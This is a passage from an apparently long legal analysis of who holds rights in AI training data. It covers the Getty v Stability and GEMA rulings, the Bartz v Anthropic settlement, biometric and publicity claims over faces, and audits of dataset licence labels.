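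English law also requires the owner's signature. Clicking "I Accept" counts as signing, but Getty could not always show that anyone had clicked. When iStock, another stock site in the group, moved its contributors to new terms, it let them put off answering the form, but after a certain date it treated those who had not answered as having agreed. Getty conceded that these contributors had not signed. The judge could not tell whether the two photographers whose records she examined had signed the new terms, although she accepted letters from both as evidence that they had signed earlier ones. She refused to infer from one contributor's signature that others on the same terms had signed.

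These defects matter more for suing over a picture than for using it, because an unsigned or non-exclusive agreement can still entitle Getty to license the picture to customers. A developer negotiating with Getty would need to know whether the photographer had let Getty license the picture for training, a question the court did not have to decide at trial.

The judge also declined to say how many of Getty's pictures Stability had used. She called settling the rights in each work "plainly impractical". A picture being in LAION's list did not prove that Stability had trained on it, because the developers filtered the list before training.

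### What the courts have still to decide

Getty won only a narrow ruling on trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images bearing its watermarks. The copyright claim failed because the judge held that a model that stores no copies of the pictures cannot be an infringing copy. Getty had not argued that Stable Diffusion stores them, so she did not have to weigh memorisation evidence of the kind GEMA brought against Suno. *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (University of London, 2026) points out that the court made no finding on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court, 16 December 2025), the judge dismissed the training claims but had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that the dismissal would not be mistaken for such a finding.

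She also gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. Getty took that point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty relies on a provision that treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed. If the Court of Appeal applies that provision to models, a developer could no longer avoid British copyright law just by training abroad. The rulings on title and signatures would then decide which pictures Getty can sue over.

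Getty's American case concerns the training itself. It began in Delaware, and Getty refiled it in California in August 2025. In December, Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the case was continuing and that Getty intended to use the English court's findings of fact in it. An American court will not apply the English rule against licences to a corporate group, but Getty will again have to show that it owns or exclusively controls each work it sues over. Other image owners are suing too. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that the automotive photography company Evox Productions has sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt in California over at least 100,000 of its pictures.

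### Can a photographer rely on the agency's notice?

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION in Hamburg over one picture. In 2021, LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from a stock agency's website so that software could check whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's website terms prohibited using automated programs to download or scrape its content. The case tested whether such terms count as a reservation of rights against text and data mining, and whether a photographer can rely on a reservation that the agency wrote.

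In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim, relying on the German exception for scientific research, which applies even if the rights holder has reserved their rights. It treated building the dataset as a step in research. Stability admitted in the English case that it had given LAION access to computing facilities, but the Hamburg court found no proof that a company had decisive influence over LAION.

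The court also commented on the general mining exception, although it did not need to do so to decide the case. It thought that Kneschke could rely on the agency's reservation, which is sensible because a photographer cannot add a notice to the agency's website. But this leaves the photographer dependent on what the agency writes and where a scraper finds the picture. A customer who has licensed the photograph may post it on a page with no reservation, and the EU directive does not make clear whether a notice on one site protects copies on another.

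Under the German statute, a reservation for online material is effective only if it is machine-readable. The regional court leaned toward accepting ordinary prose, because software can now interpret it. It found support in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to identify reservations with state-of-the-art technology. The directive's preamble also helps photographers, because it lists a website's terms and conditions among the ways to make a reservation.

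In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and took a stricter view. It held that software must be able to interpret a reservation and act on it, using the technology available at the time of the download. Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could have processed the agency's terms in this way. LAION could therefore rely on the general mining exception as well as the research exception. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

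This reasoning helps developers less each year, since a language model in 2026 can easily read a ban on scraping. But a downloader may never open the page that contains the terms. LAION found its image addresses in Common Crawl, an existing archive of the web, and a downloader that works through such a list goes straight to the image file. A notice embedded in the file's metadata would at least reach the downloader, unless someone had stripped it out.

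Only holders of copyright or related rights can make such a reservation. The woman in the café picture holds neither, so she has to rely on the law that protects her likeness and personal data.

### The person in the picture

Alison Chang was a teenager in Texas when a youth counsellor from her church photographed her at a car wash and posted the picture on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The counsellor used a standard Creative Commons licence that let anyone reuse the picture, even commercially, if they credited the photographer. In 2007 Virgin Mobile Australia used it in an advertising campaign with the slogan "Dump your pen friend". The company had a copyright licence but had never asked Chang for permission.

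Chang's family sued in Texas. They also named Creative Commons as a defendant, but soon dropped that claim. In *Chang v. Virgin Mobile* (2009), a federal court dismissed the Australian company from the case because it had too little connection with Texas. No court decided whether the advertisement had violated Chang's rights. The case still illustrates the gap clearly, because publicity law most plainly covers the use of a person's face in an advertisement, and the photographer had no power to license that use.

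The current Creative Commons licences, version 4.0, explicitly exclude moral rights and "publicity, privacy, and/or other similar personality rights" from the permission. Licensors do agree not to assert any such rights of their own, as far as the permitted reuse requires. A self-portrait is therefore much safer to reuse than a picture of someone else, although a dataset would show the same licence for both. The first version of the licences included the licensor's assurance that, after reasonable inquiry, they knew of no infringement of anyone's privacy or publicity rights. Creative Commons removed this assurance from version 2.0, the version on Chang's picture.

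Pictures under these licences became training data for face recognition in January 2019, when IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset of about a million face images from a collection of some 100 million Flickr photographs and videos. IBM wanted to help developers build systems that work equally well on different groups of people. Its software measured features such as the distances between parts of each face, and estimated each person's age and gender. In March 2019 NBC News reported that the photographers and the people in the pictures did not know about this use. Creative Commons responded that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy.

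### Is training on a face a use of likeness?

IBM did not show anyone's face to sell a product, so a publicity claim would be open to the same doubt as a claim over training on a singer's voice. Illinois's Right of Publicity Act, for example, covers the public use of a person's identity in connection with selling, advertising or fundraising. A developer can argue that training happens out of public view and that the model learns what faces look like in general. The developer can add that one face among millions contributes almost nothing, and that its value to the developer does not depend on whose it is.

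People in the pictures have better arguments under California law. Its statute covers the knowing use of a photograph "in any manner, on or in products", and its common law covers using someone's identity to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise". A developer gains an advantage from the faces it trains on, and a model is a product. But a photograph that helped adjust a model's parameters is not obviously "in" the model. The claim would be much stronger if the model had memorised the picture and could reproduce the person recognisably. It would also be stronger against a company that sells a face dataset, because the pictures are the product.

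The argument that training is not a use seems the better one under the existing statutes when the person is unknown and their face never reappears in the model's output, because the developer is exploiting something more like a measurement than an identity. The argument is weaker for celebrities, since a developer may want their pictures so that users can ask for them by name.

The question does not arise under biometric law, which does not require anyone to exploit an identity. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company may not "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" a person's biometric identifiers, including scans of face geometry, without written notice and consent. The state legislature regulated collection because people can change a stolen account number but cannot change their biometric features after a leak. Individuals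 can sue under the Act, and in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

Two Illinois residents whose pictures were in IBM's dataset, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon. IBM pointed out that the Act excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers. A federal judge in Chicago rejected this defence in 2020, since a scan of face geometry can be an identifier even if software takes it from a photograph. Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022, because the Act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois and they had handled the dataset elsewhere. Their wins left the 2020 ruling on face scans intact, but showed that developers can avoid liability under the Act if they handle the data outside Illinois.

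The exclusion for photographs still matters for image generators. If a developer trains on the café picture without measuring the woman's face, she would struggle to show that it collected a scan rather than a photograph. She would have a stronger claim against a developer that first ran face analysis on the dataset, for instance to sort or filter the pictures. Even then, the measurements might have to be capable of identifying her, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). European data protection law is broader, because it covers pictures of identifiable people whether or not anyone measures their faces, and it also covers recordings of their voices.

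The woman's model release may not be enough either. A release for any purpose in any medium would make it hard for her to object to an advertisement, and it might defeat a publicity claim over training. But the Illinois Act requires a company to tell her in writing, before it collects her biometric data, that it is doing so, why, and for how long. Few older releases would meet that standard. In March 2022 Getty introduced a model release that specifically covers biometric data and machine learning, which suggests it did not want to rely on the old wording. Pictures added to its library under earlier releases lack that consent unless someone has since asked the models for it.

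## Who holds rights in the texts inside a text corpus?

A text corpus is a dataset of written documents, such as books and web pages, that developers use to train language models. Suppose one of its documents is the American edition of a Norwegian novel. The novelist owns the copyright in the original. The translator normally owns a separate copyright in the English wording, unless the contract made the translation a work made for hire. The American publisher holds an exclusive licence to print and sell the English text. An illustrator licensed the drawings for this edition only, and a music publisher gave permission to quote four lines from a song at the start of the novel.

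A developer that copies the ebook copies all of this. In 2025 the largest copyright settlement in American history set payments for such copying, but most of the people in this example would have received nothing from it.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded about seven million ebooks from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Three authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic won a fair use ruling in 2025, but the ruling left the pirated copies for trial, and the parties settled that summer for $1.5 billion. Anthropic denies wrongdoing and has represented that none of these files were in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

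The settlement covers 482,460 works. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a book had to meet these conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two libraries.
- It had an ISBN, the book trade's standard number, or Amazon's equivalent.
- Someone had registered its copyright with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
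- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

The book also had to appear on a fixed list of works. If the lawyers left out a book that met every other condition, its owners got no money but kept their right to sue.

The listed works amount to about 7% of the files. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) attributes the gap to duplicates, foreign editions and books without a timely registration or a standard number. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that foreign owners are less likely to have registered in the United States. Copyright does not depend on registration, so a book's absence from the list doesn't show that it is unprotected. The court wanted registrations because they are evidence of ownership and allow claims for statutory damages, which are fixed by law and need no proof of loss. The standard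 numbers let the lawyers match pirated files to registrations.

These conditions made the case manageable, but authors could lose their payment because of someone else's oversight. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who missed out on payment for three books because the publisher had never registered them.

Under the settlement described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, each claimed work receives the same amount, about $3,000 before costs. For most books, the author and the publisher each take half by default if both have rights in the book, but either can claim a different share under their contract. Textbooks and other educational works have no default split because their contracts vary too much. If the owners cannot agree, a court-appointed Special Master decides,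 and nobody can appeal. An author whose rights have reverted from the publisher receives the whole payment.

The equal split reflects how publishing contracts commonly divide money from infringement claims. It spares the administrator from reading hundreds of thousands of contracts, but many authors resent it. Writer Beware calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury could receive about $21 million for its 14,087 listed titles.

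One owner could also take a book out of the settlement for everyone, so if either the author or the publisher opted out, both lost their payment. Valid opt-outs removed 1,802 works.

The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, by which time owners had claimed more than 91% of the listed works. Two groups of lawyers then appealed over fees, and a class member filed a late appeal against the settlement itself. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), both sides agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, assuming the late appeal did not go ahead. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reported that authors began receiving money that week, with a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work. Anthropic's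 last payment into the fund is due by September 2027. Owners who still disagree about how to split a book's award must wait for a later round.

### The people inside the book

The settlement treats each book as one work and pays whoever owns the right to reproduce it. It also pays "beneficial owners", people who gave up that right in exchange for royalties. Whether each contributor to the Norwegian novel gets paid depends on this test.

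A translator who earns royalties can claim a share, but one who took a flat fee gets nothing. The Norwegian novelist may also have a claim, and the Authors Guild expects the administrator or the Special Master to resolve such overlaps. The illustrator would probably get nothing, since licensing drawings for a fee does not make someone an owner of the book. Narrating the book does not either, although some audiobook narrators' names appeared in the settlement's search tool because the database had also drawn on audiobook records.

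Writers in anthologies are also at a disadvantage. A publisher usually registers an anthology as a collective work, and if the contributors kept their copyrights, that registration covers only the selection and arrangement. A short story would therefore need its own registration and its own ISBN, and hardly any have both.

The music publisher that owns the four lines of song has no claim to the settlement money. But the settlement binds only the owners of the listed books, so the publisher has not given up any rights. It could still sue Anthropic for copying the lines, subject to fair use and the usual deadlines.

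Even the owners who accepted payment from the $1.5 billion settlement released only their past claims. They can still sue over Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and received no licence for future training on the books.

### Google Books and the price of an insert

In 2008, Google, authors and publishers proposed a settlement that would have paid the owners of nested works as well as the owners of the books containing them. The authors and publishers had sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books without permission. The settlement would have paid at least $60 for each book, $15 for each complete "insert" and $5 for each partial one. An insert was material such as a foreword, poem, letter or song lyric whose copyright belonged to someone other than the book's copyright owner. The music publisher in the example could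 have claimed $5 for its four lines.

The definition left out photographs and most other pictures, so photographers and illustrators filed their own lawsuit in 2010. Google could list the books it had scanned, but the owners of inserts had to come forward and identify the books that contained their work, because an insert such as a poem has no number of its own to search for.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011 because it would have let Google sell access to whole books unless their copyright owners objected, which went far beyond the scanning that the lawsuit was about. Inserts had little to do with his decision. Google later won the case on fair use, so nobody received the insert payments.

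Google's settlement would have paid insert owners small sums and ended their claims, while Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* paid them nothing, and Anthropic remains exposed to their claims. The *Bartz* settlement was much easier to administer because its lawyers only had to identify books. As a result, a developer cannot tell from a list of cleared ISBNs whether it has cleared everything printed in those books.

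### A song lyric on a web page

Lyrics appear across the web, on fan sites, in reviews and on sites that publish mainly lyrics. They belong to the songwriters or their music publisher, regardless of who runs the page. German law treats the words and music of a song as separate works that their authors have combined, so GEMA could sue OpenAI over lyrics and Suno over tunes.

The OpenAI case concerned nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*, users only had to ask for the text or refrain of a named song for ChatGPT to produce much of the original almost word for word. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about what the models had retained.

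OpenAI offered three main defences:

- Its models learn statistical patterns from the dataset as a whole and store no particular text.
- Users' prompts cause the outputs, and OpenAI does not control those prompts.
- The European exceptions for text and data mining cover the training.

In November 2025 the court rejected all three. Using much the same reasoning it later applied to Suno, it found that the models had memorised the lyrics, and it did not require GEMA to show where in the parameters they were stored. It accepted that the data-mining exception generally covers training but refused to extend it to memorised text. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company had chosen the training data and built and run the system. It also held that the quotation exception did not apply.

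The ruling is under appeal. It matters for web text because a model is especially likely to memorise a lyric that appears on hundreds of sites. The court acknowledged that developers cannot easily remove memorised text from a trained model, but expected them to prevent further infringement.

### The music publishers against Anthropic

In a similar American case, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to all 499 songs in the case, both by training on them and in Claude's outputs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they complain of three kinds of output: the original lyrics, distorted versions, and new lyrics that serve as substitutes. The publishers argue that they can show infringing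 outputs, which the authors who lost fair use rulings in 2025 did not. They also contend that Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics and added safeguards only after the publishers sued.

PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports the company's argument that training on the lyrics was transformative fair use. Anthropic says the lyrics were part of ordinary web text and that it trained on them along with billions of other works. It also argues that the publishers have no right to a market for training licences, and notes that Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw no sign of AI materially harming royalties.

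Anthropic argues that when Claude's output infringes, the direct infringer is the person who typed the prompt. It adds that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples. If the owner of a lyric asked Claude for it, the output may not infringe, because the owner arguably authorised that copy, but it is still evidence that the model retained the text. Anthropic also says it had safeguards before the suit and has since strengthened them.

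Anthropic says the publishers dropped their claims that it was liable for other people's infringement. So if the judge accepts the argument that users make the copies, the publishers may have no remaining claim over the outputs, although their claim over training would survive. The same argument failed in Munich because the court looked at who had built the system.

At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She seemed less receptive at another hearing, where she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The three kinds of output raise different questions. A word-for-word lyric competes directly with the licensed original,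 while a new lyric in a similar style counts as harming the publishers only if the judge accepts the theory of market dilution. She had not ruled by late October.

Other publishers have since sued over the pirated books. On 28 August 2026, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. The complaint covers tens of thousands of compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026). The publishers say Anthropic obtained their lyrics and sheet music by torrenting, which usually uploads parts of a file to other users while downloading it. They seek up to $150,000 for each work, plus up to $25,000 for each time Anthropic allegedly removed copyright information, such as a songwriter's credit.

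Sony and Warner are suing Anthropic over the same downloads as in *Bartz*: five million books from Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. The *Bartz* settlement covered the owners of the listed books but left out the owners of nested works, so Anthropic now faces claims from owners of songs that it allegedly copied in those downloads.

It is unclear whether these claims will succeed. Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed a second case in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, many of them in sheet music and songbooks. In early November a judge dismissed the claims in that case but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

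### What a lyric site can license

A legitimate lyric site pays music publishers, often through an intermediary, for permission to display the lyrics. Unless the contract says otherwise, the site cannot authorise anyone else to copy them, whether for training or for another website. It can license only what it owns, such as its commentary on the songs, so an open licence at the foot of every page covers the commentary but not the lyrics.

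Genius, a site whose users transcribe and annotate lyrics, also has little power to forbid copying. It suspected Google of taking its transcriptions, so it planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. When the pattern turned up in Google's search results, Genius sued for breach of its website terms. A trial court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. The courts reasoned that the contract claim was really about copying, so federal copyright law displaced it. Genius could not sue for infringement because it did not own the copyright in the lyrics.

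This does little to protect a developer, because the songwriters and their publishers can still sue. In Europe the site's terms may carry more weight. The Hamburg court in Kneschke's case thought a photographer could rely on an agency's notice against data mining, and a songwriter could make the same argument about a licensed lyric site.

### One licence for a whole corpus

Lyrics and books often reach developers inside corpora that carry a single open licence. Dolma, FineWeb and TxT360, three large collections of web text, all use the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By). Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that this licence does not cover the individual documents, whose copyright remains with their authors.

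ODC-By is a collection licence that covers the compilers' rights in the corpus as a compilation. In the United States, those rights are mainly copyright in the selection and arrangement of the documents. The EU adds a database right for anyone who invests substantially in gathering or checking the contents. A document licence comes from the owner of a particular text. Without one, a developer has to rely on an exception such as fair use.

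The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte corpus of text from 30 sources, in which each document is either in the public domain or under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. This rules out Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. The researchers trained two modest-sized models on the corpus. The models performed about as well as Meta's older Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets.

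Their main worry was "license laundering", which happens when someone redistributes another person's work under a licence they had no right to give. They therefore used a source only if they were confident that the licence information came from the copyright holder. Three well-known sources failed this test:

- **OpenAlex**, an index of scholarly papers, is known to give inaccurate licence information.
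- **YouTube Commons** is a collection of video transcripts. The uploader of a video may have applied an open licence to somebody else's speech.
- **A Hacker News dataset** on the Kaggle website contains posts from a discussion forum that has no open licence.

The researchers still transcribed 1.1 million videos from more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels that publish original, openly licensed material.

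Licences were harder to verify for web pages. A program searched 52 snapshots of the Common Crawl web archive for pages with a Creative Commons mark, but it also caught pages where the mark applied only to an image. So the researchers checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text and kept only those where everything was under a Creative Commons licence. This site-level check relies on each owner having the right to license every article and quotation on the site.

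Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge several remaining problems. The corpus probably still contains some text that was reposted under an open licence without the rights holder's permission. Authors may have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024. A public-domain government report may quote a book that is still in copyright. A corpus can credit its sources, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the texts that influenced it, so crediting authors in the output remains an unsolved problem.

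### Stricter about licences, looser about one source

The GPT-NL Public Corpus was built mainly to train a Dutch language model. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) hold that developers should have permission from copyright holders, through written consent or an open licence. They accept fewer licences than the Common Pile does because they assume a model might count as a derivative work, meaning an adaptation of its training texts.

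This assumption rules out "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result under the same terms. A company that distributed its model could not then keep it proprietary. Wikipedia uses a share-alike licence, so the team left it out. They replaced it with Dutch sentences made from facts in Wikidata, a related database that its contributors have released without restrictions. The Common Pile, by contrast, includes Wikipedia.

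Whether a model is a derivative work is unsettled. The Munich rulings on memorisation give some support to the Dutch team's assumption that it is, at least for texts that a model has kept. But that assumption also causes a problem with the ordinary attribution licences the team accepts, because an adaptation must credit the original author. A public list of sources might be enough, since Creative Commons allows credit in any reasonable manner. Still, the team has been less careful to avoid the attribution condition than another condition of open licensing.

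GPT-NL's method is more precise on web pages. Its software records where on a page it found a licence, because a mark in the footer usually covers the whole site, while one in the middle may cover a single picture. To avoid any false positives, the team kept only marks in headers and footers and dropped any site with licences they did not accept. One potential false positive was a footer stating that the site's icons were under an open licence, which does not cover the text.

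The team also used English and Spanish transcripts from YouTube Commons, which the Common Pile had rejected, and machine-translated them into Dutch. If an uploader had no right to license a talk, neither the transcript nor the translation is cleared. The team published its corpus under a Creative Commons attribution licence, but this cannot fix a defective licence on a document within it. Creative Commons permissions are expressly "non-sublicensable". Each author licenses every user directly, and the compilers cannot give permission on an author's behalf.

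### One page under one licence

Suppose a music magazine publishes an online article about the song "Tin Harbour". A freelance journalist wrote the article, which quotes the whole chorus. The page also has an agency photograph of the singer and comments from forty readers. A crawler copies the page into a corpus of text and images, and the compilers release the corpus under ODC-By.

| What the corpus contains | Usual rights holder | Can the corpus licence grant it? |
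|---|---|---|
| Selection and arrangement of the documents | The compilers | Yes |
| European database right in the corpus | The compilers, if they made the investment | Yes |
| Labels and notes that the compilers wrote | The compilers | Yes |
| The article | The journalist, or the magazine if it bought the rights | No |
| The chorus | The two songwriters or their music publisher | No |
| The photograph | The photographer, who may have licensed it to the agency | No |
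| The singer's likeness | The singer | No |
| The comments | Each reader who wrote one | No |

The corpus licence does not cover rights held by anyone connected with a page in the corpus. A developer could rely on it to copy the corpus without the compilers objecting, but would need another basis for using the page's contents.

Suppose the magazine has put a Creative Commons attribution licence in its footer. The licence covers the article if the magazine bought the necessary rights from the journalist, but it covers the photograph only if the agency agreed to open licensing, which would hurt the agency's business. A text-only corpus would avoid this problem, and any issue with the singer's likeness, by leaving out the picture.

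Whether a magazine can license its readers' comments depends on its terms of use. Some sites, such as the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, require contributors to accept an open licence when they post. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange posts for that reason. If the magazine's terms only let it publish the comments, it cannot license them to anyone else.

The chorus is the hardest part to clear. The magazine may have quoted it lawfully without permission, because copyright law has an exception for criticism and review. That exception covers only the magazine's own use and doesn't let it license the chorus to others, so the developer needs a separate licence or exception. Neither corpus's filter would be likely to catch the problem, because the page has an open licence in its footer and the filters check for licences, not for other people's words inside the text.

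## What have audits of dataset licences checked, and what did they find?

The filters used to build open text corpora check each page for a licence but miss other people's words included in the text. Published audits of dataset licences are usually even less detailed, recording one licence for a whole dataset. Many developers download datasets compiled by others and rely on the licence shown on the hosting website, so errors there spread quickly.

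Suppose the photographer who took the café picture publishes a dataset of such pictures under a Creative Commons attribution licence. The licence label on the hosting website can fail a developer in three ways:

- **Missing label.** The website shows no licence, although the photographer chose one.
- **Wrong label.** The website shows a licence the photographer did not choose, such as one that waives all rights.
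- **Partial label.** The website shows the correct licence, but it covers only the photographer's copyright and not the woman's likeness or the mural.

Researchers have counted missing and wrong licence labels across thousands of datasets. The large audits have not counted partial labels, which cover only some of the rights in an item, because none of them records those rights separately.

### Missing labels

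The first large audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks. The audit compared the licences stated by the datasets' creators with those shown on Hugging Face, where developers share datasets and models; GitHub, where they share code; and Papers with Code, an index of research. Annotators accepted a licence only if the creators had applied it to the data and not just to the accompanying code.

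Each website listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets, but the datasets' creators had often stated one elsewhere, such as in the paper introducing the dataset. The annotators found licences for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that had none listed on Hugging Face. Most of these gaps were therefore record-keeping problems that a careful developer could fix. The annotators found no licence anywhere for 31% of all the datasets.

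Researchers disagree about what developers may do with datasets published without a licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that such datasets impose no conditions, so developers can often treat them as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, hold that the rights holder keeps full copyright. Their view fits copyright law better, because a developer who copies protected work needs permission or an exception, and a missing licence doesn't provide either.

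A 2025 study by Stalnaker and colleagues, cited by Jewitt and colleagues, found no recognisable licence tag on 74.7% of all datasets on Hugging Face. The full Hugging Face collection is much larger and more obscure than the 1,858 popular datasets, so the two figures do not show a trend.

A dataset labelled with a licence may still lack the licence text. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use, provided that anyone who passes on a copy includes the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether datasets came with these documents. They assembled 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. The chains contain 3,338 datasets, and the team checked the 1,015 in chains with a permissive label at every step.

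A program searched each dataset's likely licence files for text that matched at least 90% of a known licence. It found a match in 36 of the 1,015 datasets (3.5%). Only 30 had a notice that named a copyright holder, and only 23 had both the licence text and the notice. The results for models were about as poor, but 74% of the applications had both. The team suggests that the websites' designs explain the difference, because GitHub users customarily add a licence file while Hugging Face users choose a licence in the description page. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of the 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face had both.

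Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence and leave a developer without permission. This seems too strong for a developer who only trains on the data, since the conditions apply mainly to passing on copies. The text of the MIT licence is also easy to look up, so a court might well treat the tag as permission. The missing name is a bigger problem for a provenance audit, because without it the auditor does not know who granted the licence and cannot check that person's chain of title.

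Copyright notices also tend to get lost when someone reuses the data. Among the few datasets that had both documents, only 16 of 58 links to models trained on them preserved the dataset's notice. That sample is too small to support the team's precise rate of 27.59%. The evidence is stronger for the next step, from models to applications, where 121 of 2,104 links (about 6%) preserved the model's notice.

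### Wrong labels

Mahari and colleagues also measured how often a website's licence label contradicted the dataset's creators. They report that Hugging Face showed too permissive a licence for 27% of the datasets, GitHub for 29% and Papers with Code for 16%. These figures include blank entries for datasets whose creators had restricted use, so they combine missing labels with wrong ones.

Hugging Face listed 462 of the audited datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators agreed on 176 of them. For another 122, the datasets' creators had limited use to non-commercial or academic purposes, and for the remaining 164 the annotators found no licence for the data. About a quarter of the commercial labels therefore contradicted the creators' stated wishes. A frequent cause was that contributors applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

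This audit treated the licence that a dataset's creators declared as the correct one. The annotators could check that the website repeated it accurately, but they did not check whether the creators had the right to grant it. Mahari and colleagues assume that creators hold some copyright in their dataset, and acknowledge that third parties often own content inside it. Their example is SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose creators took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid people to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The creators can license the questions, but the paragraphs belong to Wikipedia's contributors.

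The audit recorded where each dataset's text came from, which would help someone trace its contributors. When a dataset had several licences, the annotators classified it by the strictest. This protects a developer from breaking a known condition but does not preserve which licence covers which part.

A licence label can also become inaccurate as data moves between projects. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and sorted the licences into seven categories. They use "license laundering" more broadly than the Common Pile team did, for any case in which a licence's terms disappear along the chain or a model trained on a dataset with no licence is given one.

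One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, which has an Apache-2.0 label and appears in 1,656 applications. Its developers declared 21 training datasets. Nine of these have no licence and three have share-alike licences, but the model's label doesn't show this.

Overall, 62.3% of the chains included a dataset, model or application with no declared licence. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. These include popular datasets such as ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

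In the other 87,639 chains every step had a licence, and the team checked whether its category survived. Permissive licences were still there at the application in 95.1% of cases, but no category that imposes real obligations reached 7%:

- **Share-alike** terms survived in 739 of 15,678 cases, or 4.7%.
- **Copyleft** licences, which require anyone distributing adapted software to share its source code, mostly vanished when a developer trained a model. Only 0.9% survived that step.
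- **Machine-learning licences**, which can ban uses such as surveillance, survived training 55.8% of the time. Only 4.2% survived the step from model to application.

In most cases a permissive licence replaced the lost one. This also explains part of the 95.1%, because developers who choose permissive licences by habit will often match a permissive dataset by coincidence.

Whether a missing share-alike term is a breach depends on whether a model is an adaptation of its training data, the same unsettled question that the GPT-NL team faced. If it is not, a developer can train on share-alike text and release the model under an Apache licence without breaking any condition. The team's figures reliably show that the terms disappear from the labels, so a developer who wants to know about them has to check the datasets.

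Even that is impossible for most models, because only 7.1% of those on Hugging Face declare their training data. The chains therefore come from a small and mostly popular minority. Jewitt and colleagues do not know whether the remaining models are better or worse. Developers who disclose their data may be more careful about licences, and those with something to hide have a reason not to disclose.

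Books3 shows the limits of checking labels and licence texts. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label. Even if its compilers had added the full licence text and a copyright notice, and every later developer had preserved both, the books would still have been pirated.

### Following a dataset back to its sources

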